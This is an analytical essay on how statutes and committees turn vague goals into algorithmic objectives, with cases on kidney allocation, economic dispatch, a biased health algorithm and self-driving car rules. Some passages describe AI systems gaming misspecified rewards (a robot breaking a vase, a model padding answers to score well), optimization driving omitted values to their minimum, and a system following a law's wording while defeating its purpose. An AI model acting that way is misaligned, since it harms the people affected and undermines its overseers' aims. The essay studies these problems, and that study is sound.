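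At the start of 2022 the rate was 25.2%. The challengers argued that Congress should have set a numerical cap or a fixed rate. The Court disagreed, 6–3, and said that its test concerns intelligible principles, not "mathematical formula[s]". Kagan gave the example of a law that would let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion. That cap would hardly limit the agency, whereas "sufficient" sets both a minimum and a maximum.

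This decision supports Coglianese and Lehr's conclusion by confirming that Congress can delegate in words, but it weakens their reasoning because the Court treated precision and guidance as separate. The FCC's formula was acceptable because it followed closely from the statute, which also describes whom the program should serve and what kinds of service qualify. A formula whose weights appear nowhere in the statute has less statutory support.

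The Court also approved the role of a private company, owned by an association of phone carriers, that prepares the projections. The FCC can revise these figures, but the rate takes effect if the agency does nothing for 14 days after announcing it. By this reasoning, a vendor could probably draft an objective for an agency as long as officials had the power to change it, though they might not understand the weights well enough to do so. The company that writes an algorithm's objective may also have a financial interest in the result, even though the algorithm has none.

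Two comments on the case suggest where courts may become stricter. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, predicts that lower courts will develop the idea that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power. Kagan contrasted actions that affect the whole economy with a technical matter such as defining "country elevator", a type of grain store. On this view, an agency might need little guidance to program traffic lights but much more to run a national system that decides who gets credit. *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, points out that Kagan cited *Loper Bright* when she read the FCC's powers narrowly. A court could likewise uphold a statute but reject an algorithm's objective because it departs from the judges' reading of that statute.

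### A statute that reads like an optimization problem

Congress has come close to writing an objective function itself. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 includes a definition of economic dispatch, the process of deciding which power plants should run and how much each should produce. It appears in the U.S. Code's *Study on the benefits of economic dispatch* and describes running plants "to produce energy at the lowest cost to reliably serve consumers", within the operating limits of the plants and transmission lines. In symbols:

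minimize C₁(p₁) + C₂(p₂) + … + Cₙ(pₙ)

subject to:

- p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = D
- Lᵢ ≤ pᵢ ≤ Uᵢ for every plant i
- |fₖ(p)| ≤ Fₖ for every transmission line k

Here *pᵢ* is the power that plant *i* produces, *Cᵢ* is its cost, and *D* is consumer demand. *Lᵢ* and *Uᵢ* are the least and most the plant can produce while running. The flow on line *k* is *fₖ*, and the most the line can carry is *Fₖ*.

Suppose a town needs 150 megawatts and has two plants that can each supply up to 100. The first charges $20 per megawatt-hour and the second charges $50. The cheapest plan takes 100 megawatts from the first plant and 50 from the second, and costs $4,500 an hour. If the line from the first plant can carry only 80 megawatts, the second must supply 70, and the cost rises to $5,100 an hour.

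Almost every phrase in the definition corresponds to part of the formula, and Congress made clear that cost is the objective while reliability and physical limits are constraints. But the definition leaves some choices open. "Reliably" could mean enough spare capacity to survive the failure of one large plant, or of two. "Cost" may or may not include the harm from pollution. The Department of Energy (2014) told Congress that a tax credit for electricity production and environmental rules also affect dispatch. A credit for each unit of electricity makes a plant look cheaper to whoever runs the dispatch, so Congress can change the result through the tax code without changing the formula.

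Congress also did not order anyone to solve this problem. The definition applies only "in this section", where Congress told the energy secretary to study how utilities already performed economic dispatch and whether changes would help independent power producers and consumers. Congress was describing an existing engineering practice in which most of what matters has a price in dollars, a common unit that kidney allocation lacks.

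### From the transplant act to ten attributes

The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 provides for a national body, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), to run the organ waiting lists. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) traces the network's authority over kidneys to a duty in the act to establish "medical criteria for allocating organs". That phrase doesn't settle whether a kidney should go to the sickest patient, the one who has waited longest or the one likely to live longest with it.

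The federal health department added detail in a regulation known as the final rule. Under the rule, allocation policies must rest on sound medical judgment, seek the best use of donated organs, avoid waste and futile transplants, promote patients' access, and place organs efficiently. The rule assigns no weights to these goals. It also includes side constraints. Hospitals must remain free to decline an organ, and a patient's place of residence can count only as far as the other requirements make necessary.

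According to the National Academies' *Saving More Lives and Enhancing Equity with Deceased Donor Organ Allocation Policies*, the rule also directs the network to rank patients by medical urgency, while taking into account that life-sustaining technology allows other approaches. For kidney patients, that technology is dialysis, so the network's kidney committee treats them as medically urgent only if they have lost access to it or are about to.

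The current system sorts patients into classes, and everyone in a higher class comes before everyone in a lower one. The committee has been working on a replacement called continuous distribution, which gives each patient a single score. It chose ten attributes to serve five goals: medical urgency, survival after the transplant, fairness to patients whose biology makes them hard to match, access for certain groups, and efficient placement. OPTN (2025) describes the calculation, which in symbols is roughly:

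score = w₁m₁r₁ + w₂m₂r₂ + … + w₁₀m₁₀r₁₀

Each *r* is the patient's rating on an attribute, usually between 0 and 1, and each *w* is the attribute's weight. Each *m* is a donor modifier, which raises or lowers the weight for certain kidneys. For example, the committee considered giving nearby patients extra points for lower-quality kidneys, so that those kidneys would travel less.

By late 2023, the committee had four candidate sets of weights. The table shows two, A2 and D2. D2 allows kidneys to travel farther than A2 does and permits slightly fewer transplants for the patients with the best expected survival.

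| What earns points | Set A2 | Set D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Immune system that would reject most donors' kidneys | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Joining the list before age 18 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Medical urgency | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Blood type with more competition for kidneys | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Being close to the donor's hospital | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Good expected survival, for the best kidneys | 5.5% | 4.2% |
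| Waiting time | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Earlier liver, heart or lung transplant | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Close tissue match | 1.0% | 3.0% |

Data can settle some of the ratings. For tissue matching, the committee compared transplants with two mismatches at a particular genetic site to those with one or none. One mismatch carried a 10.7% lower risk of failure than two, and no mismatches a 15.4% lower risk. Since 10.7 is about 70% of 15.4, a patient with one mismatch gets 70% of the available points. No similar calculation can show how much tissue matching should count relative to waiting time.

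The weights are easier to judge as years of waiting than as percentages. A patient earns the full waiting-time points after ten years and keeps earning at the same rate after that. Under set A2, being a child is therefore worth about 26 years of waiting. Being within 50 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, rather than 500 miles away, is worth about 15 years under A2 but only about nine under D2. (These figures leave out donor modifiers.) Both sets could be consistent with the act and the final rule, and neither Congress nor the health department chose between them.

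### Searching for weights

The committee first tried to get weights from the public. Starting in fall 2021, it ran an exercise in which people ranked attributes by importance, and it also heard from focus groups of patients and organ procurement organizations. Participants in the exercise gave distance very little importance, but people who submitted public comments repeatedly raised concerns about travel distance and efficiency. The two methods probably reached different people, and ranking abstract attributes is a different task from reacting to a proposal.

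The network then simulated how the resulting weights would have worked on past patients and donors. Larkin and White report in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* that the patients who were hardest to match got fewer transplants than under the current policy in every scenario. Putting less weight on waiting time reduced transplants for Black patients and for people who had been on dialysis for more than five years.

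Working this way, a committee has to guess a set of weights, wait for the simulation and guess again. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) observe in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* that the tools for this work had advanced little since computer simulation was introduced in 1995. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sped up the process by adding machine learning to the existing simulator, which let them predict a policy's results in close to real time. They could then examine more than 50,000 policies, which would have taken one computer more than five years at an hour per policy.

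This speed allowed the committee to work in the opposite direction. Members stated the outcomes they wanted, and the software searched for weights that would produce them. For the sets in the table, the committee asked for weights that would minimize:

- deaths on the waiting list
- transplants that fail within a year
- differences in transplant rates by blood type, geography, race and sex

The search had several constraints. Children, patients with blood type B and the hardest patients to match had to receive at least as many transplants as under the current policy. The average time recipients had waited could not fall, since a fall would mean the system was passing over people who had waited longest. Set A2 could not increase the median distance kidneys travel, while D2 could increase it by up to 25%.

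This system thus has two objectives. The score ranks patients each time a kidney becomes available, and a separate objective, which patients never see in their scores, determines the score's weights. Most of the committee's value judgments are in the second objective. The committee's published list doesn't specify how the search should weigh a death on the waiting list against, say, a smaller difference between regions.

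The simulator also assumes that hospitals will accept and refuse kidneys as they did before. Position papers now challenge such assumptions. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) describes organ allocation as a "game" in which hospitals and others respond strategically to each policy change.

### Choices the software could not make

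Many of the committee's constraints used the current policy as the minimum. This protects patients from sudden losses but also carries over value judgments from the old system. For example, the committee considered matching kidneys to patients by expected survival across the whole range. Simulations showed fewer transplants for patients aged 35 to 50 and more failed transplants among older recipients. Public comments were divided, and the network's ethics committee found the idea ethically difficult. The kidney committee saw no clear consensus, so it kept the existing rule, which gives the 20% of patients with the best expected survival priority for the best 20% of kidneys.

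In other cases, the committee had to decide which patients could lose access. A patient whose immune system would reject 98% of donors can accept one kidney in 50, while a patient at 99.9% can accept only one in 1,000. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024* (Temple, 2024) reports that raising the weight for such patients from 7% to 44% produced more transplants for the hardest to match, but also helped patients in the 80–99% range, who already had relatively good access. The MIT team therefore designed a new rating that rises steeply only near 99.9%. This reduced access for the 80–99% group, which the committee accepted to make transplant rates more equal.

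The kidney committee did not always follow the model. In a second round of simulations, kidneys for children traveled much farther than before. MIT estimated that cutting the weight for children from 15% to about 12% would reduce the median distance from 500 to about 300 nautical miles, while keeping children's access at or above its current level. The network's pediatric committee worried that a lower weight would reduce children's priority. The kidney committee feared fewer transplants for children, so it declined to cut the weight and asked for the public's view. The table shows only 10% for children, probably because the larger weight for hard-to-match patients left less for other factors.

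### The 2023 resolution and the pause

On September 5, 2023, the network's board of directors told the committee to also reduce the number of donated kidneys that go unused, reduce the number that go to patients out of sequence, and consider a faster way to place kidneys at risk of going unused. Until then, Temple writes, the main goal had been to move to a points system with minimal disruption. The final rule already mentioned waste and efficiency, so the board was giving existing aims greater priority, but it didn't say how much fairness the committee should give up for them.

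The committee could not immediately add these aims to the search, because the simulator did not predict how many kidneys would go unused. In November 2024, the network's data analysts reported on nine ways to add this prediction. The best one slightly underestimated the number of unused kidneys, and none could reliably predict how long a kidney would spend on ice before the transplant.

The committee also discussed changing the score itself, either by giving points to patients who were more likely to accept a kidney or by reversing the credit for waiting time when a kidney is hard to place. Either change might save kidneys, but the second would contradict the committee's earlier aim of giving priority to people who have waited longest.

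The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, then raised concerns in July 2025 about the committee's plan for faster placement. According to HRSA's *Modernization in Action*, the agency also had the network pause all new policy work on continuous distribution so that it could deal with organs going to patients out of sequence. After more than five years of work, the kidney score still does not appear to have taken effect.

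A score of this kind is already used to allocate lungs, and the board changed it through emergency action in early 2026. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that the lung committee's unanimous recommendations "appear to have been overridden" and asked how expert advice and clinical evidence had informed the decision. The board announced a public comment period on lung allocation in May, after it had changed the score.

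## Why written objectives leave things out

The kidney committee's search for weights did not account for donated kidneys that go unused. The search had an incomplete objective, one that omits or misstates something its authors care about.

An objective can be unpopular without being incomplete. If a committee knowingly gives waiting time less weight than many patients want, those patients can object, but the objective still matches what the committee decided.

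### Foresight, measurement and disagreement

Sometimes an objective is incomplete because nobody foresaw a case. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) discusses a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, a vase of water appears in its path. The robot earns its reward for moving boxes and loses nothing for breaking vases, so it ignores the vase.

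Sometimes the people writing an objective know that something is missing but cannot measure it. Engineers can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is much harder to reward the car for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows.

Legislators may also disagree and settle on vague words, as Britain's Parliament did with its safety standard for self-driving cars. A vague statute can still work because officials and judges can decide later what it requires. But someone has to choose the software's numbers before it can run, and that person may be an engineer.

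These causes need different remedies. Testing can reveal unforeseen cases, and better instruments can measure more of what people value, but neither can show what legislators would have agreed on if they had kept negotiating.

### The comparison with contracts

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts for decades. A complete contingent contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every possible situation, but in practice nobody can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

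"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" argues that objectives have gaps for reasons similar to those that leave gaps in contracts. Contracts leave things out because the parties can't think of everything, drafting costs money, and courts cannot verify some facts. Objectives leave things out because designers overlook side effects, engineering costs money, and engineers don't know how to build some rewards. The paper concludes that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

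Some gaps in contracts are deliberate. The parties may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, or they may expect a court with better information to fill the gap. These gaps are the closest parallel to a vague statute, but the motive can differ. Parties waiting for information may already agree on what they want, whereas legislators who disagree about values may still disagree once they know the facts.

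Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, extend the comparison to large language models. Developers use human raters' comparisons to train a second model, whose scores then guide the language model's training. The usual formula is:

chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = e^(r_A) ÷ (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Here *r* is an answer's score. If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that raters will prefer A about 73% of the time. The scores come from a limited set of comparisons and reflect only what the raters noticed. For example, a model trained to be helpful may learn to write long answers because they score well, even when the extra length doesn't help the user.

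### Rewarding the task that can be measured

Even when designers know what an objective leaves out, rewarding everything else as strongly as possible can draw effort away from it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests did not cover.

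In one version of their model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. Only the total amount of effort matters to the worker, so an hour on either task is equally tiring. The argument then runs as follows:

1. For a fixed wage, the worker will do a certain amount of work and will divide it as the employer asks.
2. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, an hour on that task pays more than an hour on the other.
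3. The worker therefore puts all effort into the measured task.
4. If the job is worthless without the other task, the employer does better to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

This result is extreme because the model treats effort on the two tasks as fully interchangeable. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. If the employer can measure the first task perfectly and the second not at all, the best bonus per unit of effort is:

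bonus = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂

*B₁* and *B₂* are what a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively, is worth to the employer. *C₁₂* is how much harder each task becomes as the worker does more of the other, and *C₂₂* is how much harder the unmeasured task becomes as the worker does more of it. If extra effort on either task is worth $10 and *C₁₂* ÷ *C₂₂* is 0.6, the best bonus is $4 rather than the full $10. If doing one task makes the other easier, *C₁₂* is negative and the best bonus is more than $10.

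Some firms seem to behave as the theory predicts. Fast-food franchisees pay at most 10% of sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. The pattern could also have other explanations.

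Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the lesson to AI. They suggest that engineers may need to reward a self-driving car less for speed than they could, so that weaker, less reliable rewards for cooperative driving still affect how it drives.

The analogy is limited because many teachers will teach some creative thinking without a bonus, while a system that only maximizes its objective has no tendency to do unrewarded work. If speed is the only term, halving its weight changes nothing, because the same action still gets the highest score. A language model may be closer to the teacher, since it learns much of its behavior from text before it is trained with rewards. A weaker reward could leave more of that behavior intact.

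### What hard optimization does to omitted values

A hypothetical benefits office uses software to divide 100 units of staff effort between speed, *s*, and accuracy, *a*. The value to the public is √s + √a, so each extra unit of effort on either adds less value than the one before.

| Effort on speed | Effort on accuracy | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
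| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Suppose the office starts out slow and careful, with 20 units on speed, and then installs software that maximizes speed alone. Public value at first rises from 13.4 to 14.1, its level at the even split. After that, each further gain in speed is worth less than the accuracy lost, and value eventually falls to 10.0. Evaluators who checked early would find speed and public value rising together, and might recommend continuing.

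Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, people care about a number of attributes of the world, and the objective mentions only some of them. They make four main assumptions:

- People prefer more of every attribute, and the objective increases with every attribute it mentions.
- Resources are limited, and having less of one attribute always makes room for more of another.
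- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The system keeps going until it gets as close as possible to the highest achievable value of its objective.

Under these assumptions, if the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective includes. This would raise the objective, so the system would not yet be in a final state. In the benefits office, the software could shift any effort still going to accuracy over to speed.

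The final state isn't necessarily bad, since maximizing speed might be fine if accuracy hardly mattered to the public. A second theorem describes when the harm has no limit. Roughly, if changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimization will eventually push people's well-being below any given level. The loss in the benefits office stops at 10.0 because accuracy can't go below zero and the public still values speed. If wrong decisions also led to evictions, the result could be much worse.

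Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the objective. As the system optimizes that objective, total value rises, levels off and then falls. In their simulation, the same thing eventually happens when the objective includes any two of the four attributes.

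These results apply to a model, and real systems often don't meet its assumptions. For example, when Allegheny County added homelessness to its housing score, predictions of the other harms hardly got worse, so these aims barely competed. In a benefits office, accuracy may save time by preventing appeals. If the objective counted the time spent on appeals, software that maximized speed would tend to preserve some accuracy.

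The benefits office example also shows that including an aim with the wrong weight can be better than omitting it. If the software maximizes 3√s + √a, it gives too much weight to speed but still leaves 10 units for accuracy, and the public gets 12.6. But if it maximizes 3s + a, it puts everything into speed and the public gets 10.0, the same as if accuracy were left out of the formula. A legislature adding an aim therefore needs to check the shape of the formula as well as the weights.

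Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is a side constraint that prevents the system from changing the omitted attributes. The other is to keep updating the objective so that it mentions whatever people currently care about most. If the office had 80 units on speed and 20 on accuracy, for example, it could maximize accuracy alone until it reached an even split. This works only if the system doesn't waste resources and people can change the objective before the system goes too far. If the system might sacrifice a lot of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the safest choice in their model is to switch it off immediately.

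### A health algorithm that predicted cost

In the real case mentioned earlier, where health care costs served as a proxy for illness, researchers could measure what the objective left out. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs. Patients with high scores could join a program that offered extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments.

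The researchers obtained scores and health records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the program would help them.

Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

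On average, across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. They made more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits. The algorithm predicted cost, so it missed much of the difference in illness.

To estimate the effect on the program, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups at the cutoff were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

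A test of whether the algorithm met its objective would not have revealed this problem. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. The researchers considered cost a reasonable choice in some respects, since sicker people generally cost more to treat.

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

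The new target is still a proxy, because a patient with poor access to care may have illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. The correction also depended on the researchers having the algorithm's scores, its objective and the patients' later health records. Companies usually keep such algorithms private.

### How people fill the gaps

People manage with incomplete contracts all the time, which is the best reason to think that incomplete objectives need not be disastrous. A person hired to carry boxes walks around a vase that appears in the way. The contract has no written term about vases, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that it includes implied terms from law and custom. Someone who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed.

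Public law relies on similar help, as when, in the FCC case, the Supreme Court used the rest of the statute to interpret the word "sufficient."

A general rule such as "don't break anything" can't easily replace these implied terms. Probably nobody will mind a broken vase if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but the patients may mind very much if they consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing down all of a community's norms would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. They propose building systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and assign those actions a penalty. Designers would have to build in this penalty, because a robot doesn't fear losing its job or feel guilty.

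### AI systems that interpret a law's purpose

A system that receives only a number as its reward cannot learn why someone wrote a rule. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust alignment requires natural language because people need to convey complex information about what they want. Language lets them express an unlimited number of instructions with a limited vocabulary. Today's language models can process such instructions, but LaCroix claims only that language is necessary, not sufficient.

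In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey research on legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to operate in accordance with law. Such a system could follow legal rules, use legal methods to interpret its instructions, or adopt legal structures such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. They stress that legal alignment doesn't replace regulation of the companies that build and use AI.

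Legal methods of interpretation are the most relevant to incomplete objectives. Suppose a company tells its AI system to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to identify the owner of an anonymous social media account from public information. The instruction doesn't mention this case. Kolt and colleagues suggest that the system could consider how people resolved similar cases and what the instruction was meant to achieve.

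How well an AI system can fill a gap in its written objective should depend on why the gap exists. If nobody foresaw a case, the purpose of the law will often make the answer clear. An AI system told to close benefits claims quickly, for example, could infer that it shouldn't deny them all. If the drafters left something out because they couldn't measure it, such as whether a letter to a claimant is considerate, a language model might still recognize it. Someone would have to check the model's judgments, though, which is harder without a good measure.

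Interpretation helps least when legislators disagreed. If a statute requires "prompt and accurate" decisions, a system could read every committee report and still not learn how to weigh speed against accuracy, because the legislators may never have agreed on that. A system that chooses the weighting itself is making policy.

Lawmakers also leave many questions open on purpose. Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as a lower bound for safe and ethical behavior, since many harmful acts are legal. Perfect compliance can also be a problem. For example, an autonomous vehicle that never exceeds the speed limit, even in a medical emergency, may disrupt a practice that the public and lawmakers quietly accept.

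Kolt and colleagues consider legal reasoning one of the main bottlenecks, because a system could follow a law's wording while defeating its purpose. Models are improving quickly, so this bottleneck may not last. But a system that reasons better still needs a method of interpretation, and people disagree about which is right.

### The interpreter's power

A textualist judge follows the plain meaning of a statute's words, while a purposivist judge tries to serve the statute's aim. Suppose a law requires a benefits office to decide each claim within 30 days, and a claimant's medical records will arrive on day 31. A textualist system might deny the claim on day 30 for lack of evidence, while a purposivist system might wait for the records.

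Human judges face the same choice, but they usually hear from both sides and publish their reasons, and a higher court can reverse them. An AI company could make the choice once, in training, and affect every claim the system handles, and the public might not know which method it had chosen. Kolt and colleagues note that key decisions developers make in aligning their systems are often opaque and get too little public scrutiny. They propose giving outsiders access to the specifications and system prompts in use, and requiring systems to justify high-stakes decisions. They also warn that current methods for explaining a model's output are often unreliable, so a legally sound justification might not reveal why the system made its decision.

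Courts can provide a partial check. After *Loper Bright*, American judges would have no reason to defer to an agency's software on the meaning of a federal statute. But a court can correct an interpretation only if someone challenges it, and many people who lose benefits may not have the money or time to sue.

A system that can interpret laws might also have to decide whether to follow them. Kolt and colleagues think AI systems should refuse to comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, but recognize that many cases are less clear. Letting systems choose which laws to follow could undermine equal application of the law. There is also a risk of circularity if AI systems help write the statutes and judicial opinions that later govern them.

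Stańczak and colleagues think the contract comparison can mislead people about this power by suggesting an agreement between two clearly defined parties, with a designer whose job is to complete it. A benefits system also affects claimants, who may have had no part in that agreement. They would therefore pay more attention to who forms the contract, and let affected communities keep shaping what a system optimizes. This responds to disagreement more directly than better interpretation does. But Stańczak and colleagues deliberately leave the technical details open, so a benefits office would still need to decide how to weigh speed against accuracy before turning on the software.

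## Side constraints and prohibited objectives

Legislators who disagree about how to weigh speed against accuracy may still agree that a benefits office should never produce certain results. They can prohibit those results by law without settling their disagreement.

### Goals and limits

The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished goals from limits in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person who cares about rights could adopt the goal of minimizing rights violations in the world, or could treat rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. The two approaches differ when violating one person's rights would prevent worse violations by others. Nozick imagines a mob, enraged by a crime, that is killing and burning its way through part of a town. If punishing an innocent person would calm the mob, someone trying to minimize violations would favor the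 punishment, while someone who treats rights as side constraints would rule it out.

The same problem can arise in software. Suppose the benefits office's system holds medical records, and its objective subtracts points for every record that leaks. The system might publish one claimant's file to expose a thief who was about to leak ten. A system under the side constraint "do not disclose records" could not publish the file, even to prevent the ten leaks.

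Nozick justified side constraints on the grounds that people are not merely means to other people's ends. He left open whether a constraint should give way to prevent a catastrophe. Programmers have to settle this question, because the software will either keep or break the constraint when such a case arises.

Engineers use "constraint" more broadly than Nozick did. They apply it to limits on results, such as a minimum level of accuracy, as well as to limits on what a system may do to someone.

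### Three meanings of "accuracy comes first"

A statute might tell the benefits office that accuracy comes first. Engineers could turn this into at least three different formulas.

One way to limit a serious harm is to give it a heavy weight in the objective function, but enough small gains can still outweigh the harm if the weight is finite. For example, the office might count a wrongful denial as heavily as 1,000 minutes of waiting. A change that saves each of a million claimants one minute would then improve the overall score even if it caused 999 extra wrongful denials.

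Another is a strict priority order, which philosophers call lexical because it works like alphabetical order. The software compares plans on accuracy alone and uses speed only to break ties. Exact ties are rare, so speed hardly ever matters. John Rawls, who ranked basic liberties above economic gains in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), saw this problem and noted that later principles never come into play unless the earlier ones set definite requirements that people can fully meet.

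A side constraint makes a definite demand of this kind. It requires a set level of accuracy and gives no credit for more.

The table applies these formulas to the earlier example, in which the office divides 100 units of effort between speed, *s*, and accuracy, *a*, and the public gets √s + √a. An even split gives the best possible result, 14.1.

| What the software does | Speed | Accuracy | Value to the public |
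|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes s, with a at least 30 | 70 | 30 | 13.8 |
| Maximizes s + 0.99a | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Maximizes s + 1.01a | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| Maximizes a, then uses s to break ties | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| Maximizes √s + 0.65√a | 70 | 30 | 13.8 |

The second and third rows differ by only 0.02 in λ, the weight on accuracy, yet one office does no checking and the other does only checking. Since s = 100 − a, the objective s + λa equals 100 + (λ − 1)a. If λ is below 1, every unit of accuracy lowers the score, so the software chooses none. If λ is above 1, every unit raises the score, so the software chooses as much as it can. If λ is 1, all splits score the same. Therefore, no weight makes 70/30 score higher than every other split.

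Raising the weight on accuracy from 0.6 to 0.9 would therefore not change what the office does, while raising it from 0.99 to 1.01 would change it drastically. Lawmakers can't judge a weight without knowing the rest of the formula and what the office can achieve, which is a good reason to start from the desired results, as the kidney committee did.

With square roots, as before, the software divides its effort instead of putting it all into one aim. In the last row, a weight of 0.65 gives almost the same result as the floor of 30, but the two rules give different results when the office's budget changes. If the budget falls to 60 units, the floor keeps accuracy at 30 and cuts speed to 30. The weight keeps the proportions the same, so speed gets about 42 and accuracy about 18. If the budget falls to 25, the floor is impossible to meet, but the weight still gives an answer.

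Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) analyzed a similar choice, between taxing pollution and capping it. Roughly, a fixed quantity is better when a small shortfall would do a lot of damage, and a fixed price is better when the cost of compliance could be very high. By that reasoning, a floor is better for errors that leave people without food, and a weight is better for the politeness of a letter.

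### Where floors fail

The software in the first row provides exactly the minimum 30 units of accuracy because any more would reduce its speed. If legislators chose 30 as the lowest accuracy they could tolerate, that is all they will get, even though 50 would have been best for the public. Measurement error makes this worse, because a system set exactly at the minimum may fall below it about half the time. Legislators can add a margin to the minimum, or keep some reward in the objective for accuracy above it.

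Floors can also conflict. If another law required at least 75 units of speed, the office would need 105 units but have only 100. Optimization software would report that no solution exists. A programmer would probably then replace one of the floors with a penalty for missing it, with a weight that no legislator has voted on.

Real rules contain conflicts like this. China's new rules on companion chatbots require providers to detect users in danger and contact a guardian, but also to protect users' privacy. California's new law on the same subject addresses one such conflict explicitly. A company that detects a credible and imminent threat of suicide can notify a parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child. Otherwise it must offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

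A ban on any risk of harm can rule out every action except doing nothing. Every car trip carries some risk of killing someone, so a self-driving car forbidden to take that risk could never drive. Nozick asked how likely harm must be before imposing the risk violates someone's rights, and no threshold, including zero, is an obvious answer.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), a 2025 California bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it could unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors. His concern is reasonable because language models choose words partly at random. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply once in a million conversations, a service with ten million conversations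 should expect about ten, and its developer could foresee them. Supporters might answer that a court would read "foreseeably" more leniently, but companies would bear the risk that it would not.

The alternative is to cap the probability of harm at a small number above zero. Someone then has to choose that number, a decision legislators may have hoped to avoid by writing a ban.

### Germany's rule for self-driving cars

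Germany has written both a priority order and a side constraint into its Road Traffic Act. It amended the act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Their accident-avoidance systems must follow three rules:

1. The system must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider how important each is, and human life comes first.
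3. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

The second rule is a priority order that applies only once some harm is unavoidable. A car must destroy any amount of property if that is needed to save a life, but the rule doesn't forbid it from driving. In the formula, the third rule requires every person to have the same weight, whatever their age or sex.

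The rules draw on the work of a government ethics commission, which in 2017 rejected any ranking of potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. They also fit German constitutional law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the military shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the law treated the innocent passengers as mere objects. Nozick gives a similar reason for side constraints.

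The act doesn't specify whether the number of people at risk should count. Giving each person equal weight is compatible with swerving toward one person to save five, and also with refusing to weigh one life against five. The commission said that nobody may offset victims against one another, but that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Engineers could find it hard to program a car to follow both statements.

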